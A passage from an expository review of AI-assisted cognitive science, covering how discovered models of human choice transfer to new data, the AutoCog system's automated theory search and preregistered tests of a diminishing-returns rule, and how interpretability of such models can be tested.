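Someone values another lottery, which pays $20 with a probability of 10 percent and $10 otherwise, at $11. Expected utility predicts about $10.90, while the tree still predicts $3, less than the lottery's worst prize. (Andrews and colleagues report a prediction of $10.80 and a curvature that corresponds to x^0.36, but that curve would value the first lottery at about $1.50.) Expected utility does well because its formula relates lotteries to one another, so a person's valuation of one lottery constrains its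 predictions for lotteries nobody has tried.

Andrews and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data. Three of the pools used the same two prizes in every lottery and varied only the probabilities. The forest's transfer error averaged about 5.5 times that of prospect theory after training on one of these pools, compared with about 1.4 times after training on other pools.

Applying the same curves to every lottery helps prospect theory transfer. The amount of flexibility alone doesn't explain the gap, since prospect theory is itself flexible, as its low restrictiveness showed. The forests were also at a disadvantage because each was trained on only one pool. Training on three pools narrowed the gap, so the results provide little evidence about how well a network trained on thousands of varied problems would transfer.

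### New experiments and larger models

Models trained on many experiments can be tested on the farthest kind of transfer, from one task to another. Centaur did well on some altered tasks and failed on others. To test how such transfer depends on model size, Oh and Gobet compared eight of their models, from two families and ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on new participants and on 18 experiments from outside Psych-101.

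| | Best of the eight models | Worst of the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.509 | 0.537 |
| New experiments | 0.788 | 1.033 |

The scores are average negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better. The models gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 58 to 60 percent in familiar experiments and 36 to 45 percent in new ones. The two rows aren't directly comparable because the experiments may differ in difficulty and number of possible responses, but the spread between models was almost nine times as large in the new experiments.

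Model size therefore mattered much more for transfer to new experiments than for prediction in familiar ones. In one of the two families, making a trained model ten times larger improved its score by 0.014 in familiar experiments and by 0.104 in new ones. Before training on human choices, the same increase in size improved the score in new experiments by 0.118. Training on Psych-101 thus removed most of the benefit of size in familiar experiments but little of it in new ones.

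This suggests that the larger models do better on new experiments because of what they learned from ordinary text. That could be general knowledge about people, but it could also include descriptions of similar studies and their results. A 14-billion-parameter model with no training on human choices scored 0.869 on the new experiments, better than 11 of the 14 trained models in the full study. Adding participants would probably not help much, since each doubling of the training data brought a smaller improvement. Oh and Gobet did not vary the number of different experiments, which they think may matter more.

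The results show that large models transfer better than small ones. They don't show whether any of these models transfers better than a theory would, because the 18 experiments have no published hand-written models for comparison.

### What success and failure imply

A model can transfer without explaining anything. The rule "repeat the last choice", for example, will predict fairly well in many learning tasks. A model can also transfer well because its predictions are less extreme, which can reduce error when the new data are noisier. This may be why the random forest that Thomas and colleagues fitted to laboratory choices predicted the online choices better than BEAST did, with an error of 13.3 points against 15.9. Successful transfer is therefore stronger evidence when a simple baseline fails on the same data, and when the rule predicts a difference between the old and new situations.

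A true theory can also fail to transfer. In Eckstein and colleagues' experiments, the average learning rate for good outcomes was much higher with boxes than with buttons. A model that applied the rate for boxes to buttons would predict badly, even if people in both tasks learned by adjusting their expectations after each outcome. On Woodward's account, a local theory can explain behavior within its range, but researchers need to state that range before the test so that they can't dismiss a failure as outside it.

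To find out what failed, researchers can refit the model in stages, using part of the new data for fitting and the rest for scoring.

| What they refit | What it means if accuracy recovers at this stage |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The rule, its parameter values and the noise all carry over |
| Only the noise | Preferences carry over, but people choose more or less consistently |
| All the parameters | The form of the rule carries over, but its values are local |
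| The form, with a new search | The old form is local, or it was wrong from the start |

The laboratory network had an error of 16.6 points on the online data with nothing refitted and 12.4 with the noise refitted. A similar network trained on the online data had an error of 10.0. Refitting the noise therefore removed about 70 percent of the laboratory network's excess squared error over the network trained online. The remaining 30 percent can't be divided between parameters and form, because a network's weights are both. Researchers can separate the two in an equation or a short program.

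Researchers should refit rival models in the same way, because two free noise parameters would improve almost any model whose predictions were too extreme for the new data, whether or not it described people's preferences correctly.

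## Testing new predictions: the case of a rule found by AutoCog

A rule can transfer to new people and new problems without predicting anything that older theories didn't. A harder test is to find a situation where the rule and rival theories make different predictions, write down the rule's prediction, and only then collect people's choices. In 2026, Jagadish and colleagues did this with a rule found by AutoCog, their automated system for proposing theories and running experiments to test them.

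### How AutoCog works

A researcher gives AutoCog a task, limits on the possible experiments and models, and two starting theories. Each theory consists of a description in words, a program, and a range for every parameter. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then runs cycles of four stages:

1. **Design.** For each theory, an agent proposes an experiment in which that theory should beat the other, and a statistic that measures the difference. AutoCog simulates both theories and accepts the experiment if the statistic would separate them at the 1 percent level with 25 participants. After three failed attempts, it runs the last one anyway.
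2. **Data collection.** For each experiment, 25 people recruited online make about 96 choices between pairs of rated products.
3. **Arbitration.** AutoCog simulates both theories on every experiment so far. An agent compares the simulated statistics with the real ones and decides which theory to change.
4. **Revision.** Another agent rewrites the weaker theory's program or replaces the whole theory. It gets up to ten attempts, and keeps a new version only if that version's statistics come closer to the real ones.

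AutoCog never fits parameters to individual people. It draws them at random from ranges specified by the theory, so the score depends on the ranges as well as the formula, much as Einsiedler recommends. But the agent picks the ranges after seeing the data, which is a coarse form of fitting.

The errors below are mean squared differences between the predicted and actual share of people choosing product B, so an error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical miss of 10 percentage points.

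### The control runs

Jagadish and colleagues first tested whether AutoCog could recover a known strategy from the choices of simulated people. In each test, the simulated people used take-the-best, tallying or the weighted sum, and AutoCog started from the other two. They also replaced some of the choices with coin flips. Another language model then rated how similar each surviving theory's mechanism was to the true one, where 1 means the same rule and 0.5 a recognizable variant.

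| Choices replaced by coin flips | Error of the surviving theories | Similarity of mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.013 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.011 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.029 | 0.53 |

The starting theories had an error of 0.066. Replacing half the choices didn't make the predictions less accurate, but it lowered the similarity of the mechanisms, so AutoCog can predict behavior well with the wrong rule. These averages include both theories that survive each run. Without noise, the better of the two had an average error of only 0.0025.

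In one series of runs, the simulated people used take-the-best. AutoCog recovered the exact rule when there was no noise. When half the choices were random, it recovered the same rule but allowed a higher lapse rate. When 75 percent were random, it returned a version in which the deciding expert only makes a choice more likely. When every choice was random, it returned a rule with a lapse rate of at least 0.9, which is practically guessing.

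The odd strategies test whether the language model can find only strategies described in its training data. AutoCog reproduced alternation (error 0.003), repetition (0.005) and random choice (0.014). It was less accurate on take-the-worst (0.065), which consults the least valid expert first. It found the exact mechanism for each of the four strategies in at least two of three runs.

AutoCog did poorly on two other strategies. One uses only the least valid expert and guesses if that expert doesn't distinguish the products (error 0.141). The other picks whichever product most of the three standard heuristics reject (error 0.214). Jagadish and colleagues report that AutoCog can find theories that behave like these strategies if it runs for 20 cycles instead of five, but the five-cycle errors are very large. A theory that predicts 50 percent for every pair can't have an error above 0.25, and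 its error would be about 0.12 if the simulated people had the softmax noise and lapses that AutoCog normally assumes.

Another control replaced AutoCog's experiments with random ones. The system still recovered take-the-best in all three runs, but it never recovered repetition or take-the-worst. With its own experiments, it had recovered repetition in all three runs and take-the-worst in two. This difference agrees with the advantage Éltető and colleagues found for designed experiments, though three runs per condition is a small sample.

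### One exponent for three heuristics

In the first run with people, experts could only approve or disapprove of a product. AutoCog started from take-the-best and the weighted sum and ran ten experiments with 250 participants. In the winning theory, people add up the weights of the experts who approve a product, and

weight of an expert = validity^γ

The exponent γ differs from person to person and lies between 0 and 10. The table applies the rule to the earlier example, with A = [1, 0, 0, 0], B = [0, 1, 1, 1] and validities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

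| γ | Score of A | Score of B | Choice | Equivalent heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | B | Tallying |
| 1 | 0.90 | 2.10 | B | Weighted sum |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.14 | A | Take-the-best |

Raising the validities to a higher power shrinks the low ones more than the high ones. Above an exponent of about 4.85, the first expert outweighs the other three together, and the choice switches from B to A.

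The rule matches take-the-best only when the validities are far apart. If they were 0.90, 0.88, 0.86 and 0.84, an exponent of 10 would give A a score of 0.35 and B a score of 0.67, but take-the-best would still choose A.

Unlike the fixed halving weights, this rule with an exponent of 10 also predicts the switch to B when the first expert's validity drops to 0.55. AutoCog set new validities in each experiment, so the experiments tested whether choices depend on validity in this way.

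The rule's error over the ten experiments was 0.0097, compared with 0.0482 for the other surviving theory, in which people use take-the-best on some trials and a weighted sum on others. AutoCog found the rule by the second cycle and kept it through the fifth. The later experiments were therefore new tests of its form, and in each of those cycles one agent tried to design an experiment whose results another theory would predict better.

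Jagadish and colleagues then applied the rule, without refitting, to the 2014 study by Hilbig and Moshagen. The rule still had the lowest error, at 0.038, compared with 0.054 for the weighted sum, 0.076 for take-the-best and 0.078 for tallying. But its predictions were typically off by 19 percentage points, about twice as much as in AutoCog's own experiments.

### Two mechanisms with the same error

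In the second run, experts gave ratings on a scale, such as 0 to 5, and AutoCog started from take-the-best and tallying. It dropped both within two cycles. After ten more experiments, two theories remained.

In the diminishing-returns theory, each extra point adds less value than the one before. A rating x is worth

value = (x + s)^α − s^α

where α is between 0.1 and 1, and the shift s keeps the first point from counting too much. People then weight these values by validity and add them up. With α = 0.5 and s = 1, going from 0 to 1 adds 0.41, while going from 4 to 5 adds 0.21.

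In the threshold theory, each person considers a rating satisfactory if it is at or above their threshold. They add up the validities of the experts who gave a satisfactory rating, so someone with a threshold of 3 treats a 3 and a 5 the same.

Both theories had an error of 0.018, and the difference was far from significant (p = 0.85). The threshold theory's predictions correlated slightly better with people's choices, at 0.80 against 0.77. Jagadish and colleagues then looked at plots of the predictions and saw that 54 percent of the threshold theory's predictions lay between 45 and 55 percent, compared with 20 percent for the diminishing-returns theory. They chose the diminishing-returns theory.

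There was a reason for the choice, but it was made after looking at the results and doesn't break the tie. Squared error already penalizes a theory for hedging. If 80 percent of people choose B and the theory predicts 50 percent, the squared error for that pair is 0.09. A theory that hedges on half the pairs and still ties must do better than its rival on the other half. Bold predictions are easier to refute, which is a good reason to test a theory next, but they aren't evidence that the theory is true.

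A poorly chosen parameter range may also have pushed the theory's predictions toward 50 percent. AutoCog let the threshold be anything from 0 to 10 in every experiment. If it draws thresholds evenly, then on a scale that ends at 5, half of the simulated people have a threshold that no rating can reach. Every product looks equally unsatisfactory to them, so they guess. Limiting the threshold to the scale in use would have given a fairer comparison.

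### The preregistered tests

Jagadish and colleagues registered three predictions of the diminishing-returns theory, along with the analysis code, and recruited new participants. Each product had four ratings from 0 to 5.

**H1: People choose what the new theory predicts when an older one predicts the opposite.** Fifty people chose between products where the diminishing-returns rule predicted one choice and one of three older rules predicted the other.

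**H2** is the hypothesis that a point counts for more at the low end of the scale. In one problem, A = [1, 4, 2, 2] and B = [0, 5, 2, 2]. A is one point higher on the first rating, and B is one point higher on the second. Under diminishing returns, the step from 0 to 1 is worth more than the step from 4 to 5, so people should tend to choose A.

The third prediction, H3, was that the same differences between ratings matter less when all the ratings are higher. In one problem, people chose between A = [2, 0, 1, 1] and B = [0, 2, 1, 1]. Another version added three points to every rating. If the first expert is more valid than the second, people should favor A in both versions, but less strongly in the version with higher ratings.

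A separate group of 100 people did the problems for H2 and H3.

| Test | Result | 95% interval | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1, against the weighted sum | 63.2% of choices matched diminishing returns, 36.8% the rival | Lead of 11 to 42 points | 0.0006 |
| H1, against tallying | 67.8% and 32.2% | Lead of 23 to 48 points | < 0.0001 |
| H1, against take-the-best | 63.4% and 36.6% | Lead of 13 to 40 points | 0.0001 |
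| H2 | 58.2% chose the low-end advantage, against 50% by chance | 54.3% to 62.1% | 0.00003 |
| H3 | 77.4% chose the target with low ratings, 74.5% with high ones | Drop of −0.3 to 6.1 points | 0.036 |

The result for H3 is only weak support for the theory. Its interval includes zero, and a two-sided test would give p = 0.07. The effect is also smaller than a strongly curved value function would predict. With α = 0.5 and s = 1, someone who chose the target 77.4 percent of the time in the example above should choose it about 68 percent of the time after the shift, but the observed rate fell only to 74.5 percent. If the theory is right, the curve is probably much closer to a straight line.

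### Which rivals the tests rule out

H1 has the largest effects but provides the least evidence about which theory is right. Its three rivals were the weighted sum, which AutoCog had considered and replaced, and two theories that AutoCog had dropped early. They did not include the tied threshold theory.

The threshold theory can also produce the H1 results. Suppose A = [5, 0, 0, 0] and B = [1, 1, 2, 2], with the usual validities. The weighted sum is higher for A, by 4.5 to 4.3, but with diminishing returns (α = 0.5 and s = 1) the score is higher for B, by 1.66 to 1.30. Someone with a threshold of 2 also prefers B, because two experts with a combined validity of 1.3 rate B satisfactory, while only one expert, with a validity of 0.9, rates A satisfactory.

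H2 is a better test because it depends on where a difference lies on the scale. Tallying, take-the-best and the weighted sum don't predict any preference for the low-end step, as long as it falls on the more valid expert as often as on the less valid one. No setting of the diminishing-returns theory predicts the opposite preference, so a rate clearly below 50 percent would have refuted the theory.

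The threshold theory's prediction for H2 depends on people's thresholds. In the example, a person with a threshold of 1 chooses A, a person with a threshold of 5 chooses B, and everyone else sees a tie. If thresholds are spread evenly, as in AutoCog's version, the two groups cancel out and the theory predicts that 50 percent choose A. H2 therefore counts against that version. But the theory predicts that 66 percent choose A, even without noise, if 40 percent of people have a threshold of 1, 25 percent a threshold of 2, 15 percent a threshold of 3, 12 percent a threshold of 4 and 8 percent a threshold of 5. In that case, 52 percent see a tie and split evenly between A and B.

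The two theories may be so hard to separate because averaging over this group produces a curve with diminishing returns, although no individual in the group has one. The share of the group that finds a rating satisfactory rises from 40 percent for a 1 to 65, 80, 92 and 100 percent for the higher ratings. AutoCog scores theories on choices averaged over people, and the preregistered tests also average over people.

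To separate the two theories, a researcher could raise one rating from 0 to 5 with everything else fixed, repeat this many times with the same person, and plot their choices. The person's preference should jump once and otherwise stay flat under the threshold theory, but change by a smaller amount at each step under diminishing returns.

A third explanation is noise in how people perceive the ratings. Mezzadri and Woodford studied choices between options with several attributes and found that noise that depends on the values best described one group of people, while a nonlinear transformation mattered more for another. If people perceive high ratings less precisely, they may notice the difference between 0 and 1 more reliably than the difference between 4 and 5. Someone who counts the experts favoring each option would then favor A in the H2 problem without valuing the fifth point less than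 the first.

Jagadish and colleagues call diminishing sensitivity to ratings a previously unreported regularity, but note that it resembles the diminishing sensitivity in prospect theory. Schley, de Langhe and Long (2020) describe diminishing returns to product improvements as common marketing wisdom. In their example, two more hours of battery life matter more to a buyer when a laptop has four hours than when it has 14. H2 was a risky prediction for anyone who believed the older heuristics, but less so for someone who knew this research.

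### A third mechanism from simulated choices

In September 2026, *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* reported a new AutoCog run of 25 cycles and 50 experiments on the rating task, with Centaur in place of people. The best theory it produced was relative contextual salience. In this theory, people go through the experts from most to least valid and may stop at each one. They are more likely to stop when the difference between the expert's two ratings is large relative to the largest difference for that pair of products. If they never stop, they decide by a weighted sum.

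This theory had an error of 0.021 on the ten human experiments from the original run. A second theory from the same run had an error of 0.034, compared with 0.110 for take-the-best and 0.161 for tallying. Three quite different mechanisms have errors between 0.018 and 0.021 on the same data.

The ranking of those three is less certain than it looks. AutoCog used these ten experiments to build the two theories whose error is 0.018, whereas the third theory was built without them. The rule from the binary run had an error about four times as large on an outside study as on its own experiments. If the two theories here also did worse on new data, the third could easily rank above them. The third theory isn't entirely independent of human data, though, because Centaur had trained on people's choices in the binary version of the task.

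The preregistered tests help here even though Jagadish and colleagues ran them before this theory existed. The theory uses only the differences between ratings, so adding three points to every rating does not change its predictions. The table shows what each rule predicts, assuming that the H2 problems balance the experts' validities.

| Rule | Compared directly in H1 | Predicts the H2 result | Predicts a drop in H3 |
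|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | The theory being tested | Yes | Yes |
| Threshold, spread evenly over the scale | No | No | No |
| Threshold, low for most people | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative contextual salience | No | No | No |
| Weighted sum, tallying, take-the-best | Yes | No | No |

H2 is therefore good evidence against relative contextual salience as a complete account, although the theory's overall error was close to the best. People could still search and stop as the theory describes if they compared nonlinear transformations of the ratings instead of the raw ratings.

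When several mechanisms fit almost equally well, the implications they share are better supported than any one of the mechanisms. All three of the best theories imply that doubling an expert's rating advantage need not double its effect on the choice. That implication is safer to rely on than a curved value function, a threshold or a stopping rule. The difference between 0.018 and 0.021 is no reason to favor one mechanism, since the standard errors range from 0.002 to 0.005.

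Near-ties also appear in other automated searches. Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, describe Auto-Psych, a system that also designs experiments and recruits people for them. They ran it three times on a task in which people guess which of several pictures a one-word clue refers to. Each run ended with a different winning model. In a preregistered follow-up with 1,108 people, two of the winning models predicted people's choices significantly better than the best model the search had started from, and the third did not (p = 0.37). A researcher who had run the search only once would not have seen that other models could win.

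### Why a prediction counts for more than a fit

Philosophers distinguish accommodation, in which a theory fits evidence that was already known, from prediction, in which the evidence comes later. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts, William Whewell argued in the 19th century that a theory can't correctly predict something surprising by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes mainly "impress the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes later called the special value of prediction imaginary. He thought the extra support comes from the other reasons that usually lie behind a hypothesis proposed before the data.

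The objection is partly right. What a theory implies about a set of choices doesn't depend on when someone collected them. If the H2 data had come from an existing archive that AutoCog never used, the theory would have passed the same test. Building a hypothesis from data also doesn't always weaken the support those data give it. The philosopher Colin Howson gives the example of an urn with an unknown share of black tickets. Someone who draws many tickets and estimates the share from them has a well-supported estimate, even though it was made to fit them.

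Patrick Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, uses coin flips to argue that predicting data supports a hypothesis more than accommodating it afterward. One person sees 99 flips, recites them, and predicts that the next will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results in advance and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust only the second person about the last flip. Guessing would get 99 flips right about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts, so the second person probably has a reliable method. The timing matters here only as evidence of that method, and Keynes could accept most of this argument.

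The main risk with discovered models is overfitting. Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it doesn't guard against overfitting. One guard is to penalize a model for the size of the search that found it, but nobody knows the right penalty when a language model can propose almost any program. Testing the model on new data makes the penalty unnecessary, because the search couldn't have adapted to those data.

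Testing models on new questions can change which one performs best. In one Auto-Psych task, people see a few numbers, such as 8, 16 and 32, and judge whether another number belongs with them. Prystawski and colleagues found that one discovered model best fit the responses used in the search, but another best predicted responses to the remaining questions.

Another reply to Keynes concerns free parameters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Worrall holds that evidence used to set such a parameter supports the resulting version of a theory only if the theory's core has support of its own. In the binary run, choices that suggest an exponent of 5 provide little evidence that people raise validities to a power at all. H2, by contrast, follows from the curve for every α below 1, so the result supports the core idea and not just one setting of α.

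Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a false theory would probably fail it. If the level of the ratings made no difference, a result as strong as H2's would occur about 3 times in 100,000, so the test was severe against the older heuristics. It was not severe against a threshold theory in which most people have low standards, because that theory predicts the same result, and registering the prediction in advance doesn't change this.

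*An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2021) argues that prediction also has a disadvantage, because predicted data are more likely than accommodated data to have been manipulated or fabricated. Researchers who have announced a prediction have a reason to want new data to agree with it, whereas nobody could have manipulated older data to fit a theory that didn't exist yet. Jagadish and colleagues removed most of the opportunities for this by finalizing the problems, exclusion rules and analysis code before recruiting anyone.

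## Finding out whether people can understand and apply the rule

Jagadish and colleagues could write down H2 before collecting any choices because anyone can work out from diminishing returns, without a computer, that H2 follows. Researchers call such a rule interpretable, but the word can refer to three claims that need different tests.

| Claim | Test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A person can read the rule | Outside readers say what each line does, and someone checks their answers against the code | Whether they can tell what it predicts |
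| A person can work out its predictions | Readers predict the rule's output for new problems without running it | Whether anyone chooses this way |
| People decide this way | Researchers record what people look at, how long they take and what they say while deciding | Whether they use the same steps in other tasks |

AutoCog's one-line rule for approvals, which weights each expert by validity^γ, shows that a rule can be quick to read but hard to apply. If γ is 3.4, few readers could say offhand whether experts with validities of 0.8 and 0.7 together outweigh one with 0.9. (They do, by 0.77 to 0.70.) It is also hard to believe that anyone comparing two products raises numbers to the power of 3.4.

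### Readable code

Castro and colleagues write that their programs "can readily be interpreted" as hypotheses about cognition. Kasenberg and colleagues found that programs became harder to understand as the minimum required fit increased. They found programs at the lowest minimum easy to understand and those at the middle one understandable with moderate effort. They often could not fully understand programs at the highest minimum, but they could usually get testable ideas from them. The best-fitting programs had 2.7 times as many lines as the hand-written models and were too long and repetitive to interpret.

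These judgments come from people who built the searches and know the older models well, so a newcomer might find the programs harder to understand. Some of the readability also comes from editing after the search. Kasenberg and colleagues had a language model rewrite each simplified program more clearly, and checked on 100 short simulated sessions that the program's output stayed the same. Better comments and names make a program more pleasant to read, but they don't guarantee that a reader will interpret it correctly, as DisCo's misnamed parameters show.

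Automatic scores can't replace outside readers either. In one example from *Back to the Future* (2026), all five developers who rated a piece of code gave it 1 out of 5 for readability, while four established readability models placed it between the 74th and 92nd percentiles. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) suggests that people may struggle with equations of more than about 10 or 20 nodes, counting each operation, variable and constant as a node. LaFollette and colleagues' equation for expectations has about nine. *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025) found that most researchers who search for equations equate interpretability with having few terms, usually without stating that definition.

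Short, readable code can still be hard to understand. The search tool FunSearch produced programs for bin packing, the problem of fitting items into as few containers as possible, and its creators listed interpretability as one of the programs' main benefits. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) found that, for two of the programs it studied, a reader of the code could not have foreseen that it would beat best fit, the standard method of putting each item where it leaves the least room. The researchers eventually understood one of the two by running experiments on its behavior, much as one would with a neural network.

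### Working out predictions by hand

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiments on predicting a model's output. In the first, 1,250 people estimated apartment prices in New York, most of them with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, with its coefficients either shown or hidden. All the groups with a model saw the same apartments and the same predictions. After ten practice apartments, people in these groups guessed what the model would predict for new ones.

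People who saw the two-feature formula guessed best, and those who saw the eight-feature formula guessed worst, behind even people who had only the practice examples. Both results held with 750 new participants and lower prices.

Seeing the formula also made people worse at noticing a bad prediction. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the coefficients corrected this less than people who could not. The difference nearly disappeared when the researchers pointed out that the apartment was unusual, which suggests the details had distracted people. Someone reviewing a discovered model could therefore write down what they expect people to choose in some unusual problems before looking at its code.

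A linear formula is easier to apply than most models of choice, which end in a softmax. For two options, the softmax is the same function as in logistic regression. Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, gave 36 skilled participants the weights of small logistic models and found that the participants could not reliably reproduce what the models do. If an input has a weight of 1.61, raising it by one unit multiplies the odds by 5. That raises a probability of 10 percent to 36 percent, a gain of 26 points, but raises one of 25 percent to 62.5 percent, a gain of 37.5 points.

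Dervovic and colleagues replace the curve with a straight line, which participants used much more accurately. For a choice between two products, their approximation becomes

P(B) ≈ 1/2 + β × (score of B − score of A) / 5.2

with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off. In the earlier product problem, the weighted sum gives B a lead of 1.2. The line then predicts 73 percent for β = 1 and 96 percent for β = 2, against exact values of 77 and 92 percent. The line is useful for reasoning but not for scoring, because it gives some choices a probability of zero, and a single such choice makes the likelihood of the whole dataset zero.

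*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes how to run such tests fairly. In a forward test, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In a counterfactual test, they predict what the model will do when the input changes. The study balances cases where the model is right with cases where it is wrong, so people can't succeed by guessing the true answer. It also requires a prediction for every case, so an explanation that covers only a few cases can't score well.

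When a model predicts human choices, readers can often guess its predictions by asking themselves what they would choose, without understanding the rule. The test should therefore include many problems where the rule's predictions differ from ordinary intuition. It should also have a comparison group that sees examples of the rule's predictions but not the rule, since people learned more from examples alone than from eight coefficients.

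Testing explanations on a second network takes fewer resources than testing them on human readers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a network with the same architecture as a model to predict that model's outputs from explanations, and cites evidence that such scores correlate with people's ratings of how useful the explanations are. The method may help to screen candidates, but a network can use a list of 40 weights that no person could keep in mind. *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* speculates that people reading long programs form a rough idea of what each chunk does instead of going through every step.

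A rough idea of the rule can be enough to derive a new prediction. In the simplified programs for the task with four keys, the latest reward overwrites the value of the chosen key, while the values of the other keys drift toward the recent average reward. High earlier rewards therefore raise only the values of the other keys, which should make the person more likely to switch. Kasenberg and colleagues derived this effect from the programs and then found it in the data.

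### Teaching people a computer's strategy

A reader may predict a rule's output correctly in a quiz but be unable to use the rule while making decisions. Falk Lieder's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems has tested whether people can use such rules by teaching them strategies that a computer found. The computer was looking for the best way to plan, so success shows that people can use a strategy but not that it describes how they naturally behave.

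*Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2020) used a game in which a monkey climbs a tree along one of six paths. The rewards at the 12 stops are hidden, and looking at one costs $1. A computer calculated the optimal strategy for where to look and when to stop looking. A program called AI-Interpret then grouped examples of that strategy, discarded the groups that were hardest to describe, and searched for a short logical rule that covered the rest and earned nearly as much as the optimal strategy. The researchers turned each rule into a flowchart of plain questions. For instance, when the largest rewards and losses are at the top of the tree, people following the flowchart look only there and stop when they find a 48.

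They tested three versions of the game, with 119 to 157 people in each analysis. Click agreement is the share of a person's clicks that follow the chart, with missing clicks counted as errors. The table shows medians.

| Where rewards vary most | Agreement without and with the chart | Score without and with the chart | Score of the chart's rule | Score of the optimal strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
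| Top of the tree | 47%, 74% | 33.25, 36.80 | 39.17 | 39.97 |
| Bottom of the tree | 45%, 66% | 22.85, 24.45 | 28.47 | 30.14 |
| The same everywhere | 34%, 54% | 4.00, 6.20 | 7.03 | 9.33 |

The improvement in score was significant in the first and last versions but not in the middle one (p = 0.14). The bonuses partly explain the gap in agreement, because people with the chart earned a bonus for following it, while the others earned one for their score. The higher scores of people with the chart are more convincing than the gap in agreement, because their bonus didn't depend on their score.

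The charts were also hard to follow, even though they were short. In the version where rewards vary equally everywhere, people trained first, answered the chart's questions one at a time, and took 51 minutes on average. The analysis excluded the 20 percent who needed four or more attempts at a quiz. Even so, only a quarter of those with the chart reached 80 percent agreement.

Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, blame the format, because a flowchart of this kind only tells people whether a click they are already considering is allowed. Step-by-step instructions were easier to understand, and automatically written ones improved people's choices in planning a road trip and picking a mortgage. Other members of the group trained people instead of giving them instructions to consult. According to Becker and colleagues,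 a tutor built by Callaway and colleagues praised good clicks and made people wait after bad ones, and people then planned better in a different environment. Consul and colleagues used video demonstrations to teach strategies for much larger trees.

Researchers could adapt this method to a rule that is supposed to describe behavior by training people to follow it on new problems. If trained people need 40 seconds for a choice that untrained people make in three, the untrained people probably don't consciously go through the same steps. They could still do something equivalent without noticing, as people do when they catch a ball.

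### Evidence about the steps people take

The clicks of people without a flowchart are also evidence about whether people actually use the computer's strategy. Each click shows what information a person wanted next, and less than half of the clicks agreed with that strategy. Most experiments on choice show all the information from the start, so researchers need other measurements.

Response times can separate rules that predict the same choices. Using the validities from before (0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6), compare two product problems:

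| Problem | Lead under the weighted sum | Experts that take-the-best consults |
|---|---|---|
| A = [1, 0, 0, 0], B = [0, 1, 1, 0] | 0.6 for B | 1 |
| A = [0, 0, 0, 1], B = [0, 0, 0, 0] | 0.6 for A | 4 |

If people add up validities and slow down when the totals are close, the two problems should take about the same time. The lower one might even be quicker, because it has fewer approvals to add. If people use take-the-best, the lower problem should take longer. Arndt Bröder and Wolfgang Gaissmaier reported this kind of slowing in 2007 among people whose choices matched take-the-best and who had to recall the information.

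Eye movements can show whether people stop early, as counting lifted covers would. The order in which people look is less informative, because a person can compute a weighted sum either product by product or by adding up the differences between the products expert by expert.

Researchers can also ask people to say what they are thinking as they decide. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain that this method became less popular largely because transcribing and coding the recordings takes so much work. They automated both steps and collected reports from 640 people solving arithmetic puzzles.

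*Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* gives think-aloud reports to the language model that writes candidate programs. The best program predicted held-out choices better with the reports than without them for 43 of 72 people, and the average improvement was significant (p = 0.001). A split at least as uneven as 43 to 29 would occur by chance about one time in eight, so the average depends on large improvements for some people.

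For 50 of the 72 people, using the reports also changed which family the best program belonged to. The most common families were "explicit comparator" programs, which calculate the value of each gamble and subtract one from the other, and "integrated utility" programs, which transform and combine the payoffs and probabilities within each gamble before comparing the gambles. The study presents the changes in family as evidence that the reports reveal mechanisms that choices alone cannot.

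That conclusion needs two more checks. The first is how often two searches without the reports would put the same person in different families, since this kind of search gives varying results. The second is whether the families differ in their predictions or only in how the code is written. A softmax for two options depends only on the difference between their values, so a program that subtracts the values first can make the same predictions as one that passes both values to the softmax.

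The search used the reports to suggest programs but scored the programs on choices alone. To test a mechanism, researchers could hold back some of the reports and check whether people describe the program's steps in them. For example, if the program compares the worst outcomes first, people should talk about the worst outcomes before the others.

What people say about their decisions is still imperfect evidence of how they made them. In a study Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. Reports people give while deciding are less prone to this problem than later explanations, but neither will include a process the person never notices.

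### Language models that explain choices

A language model can write an explanation for any choice, and the explanation may be as unrelated to the model's prediction as the shoppers' reasons were to their choices. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tried to link explanation and prediction through training. For each pair of gambles, a model with 7 billion parameters wrote 12 attempts, each giving its reasoning and then the predicted percentage of people who would choose each gamble. Training then favored the attempts whose percentages came closest to the real ones.

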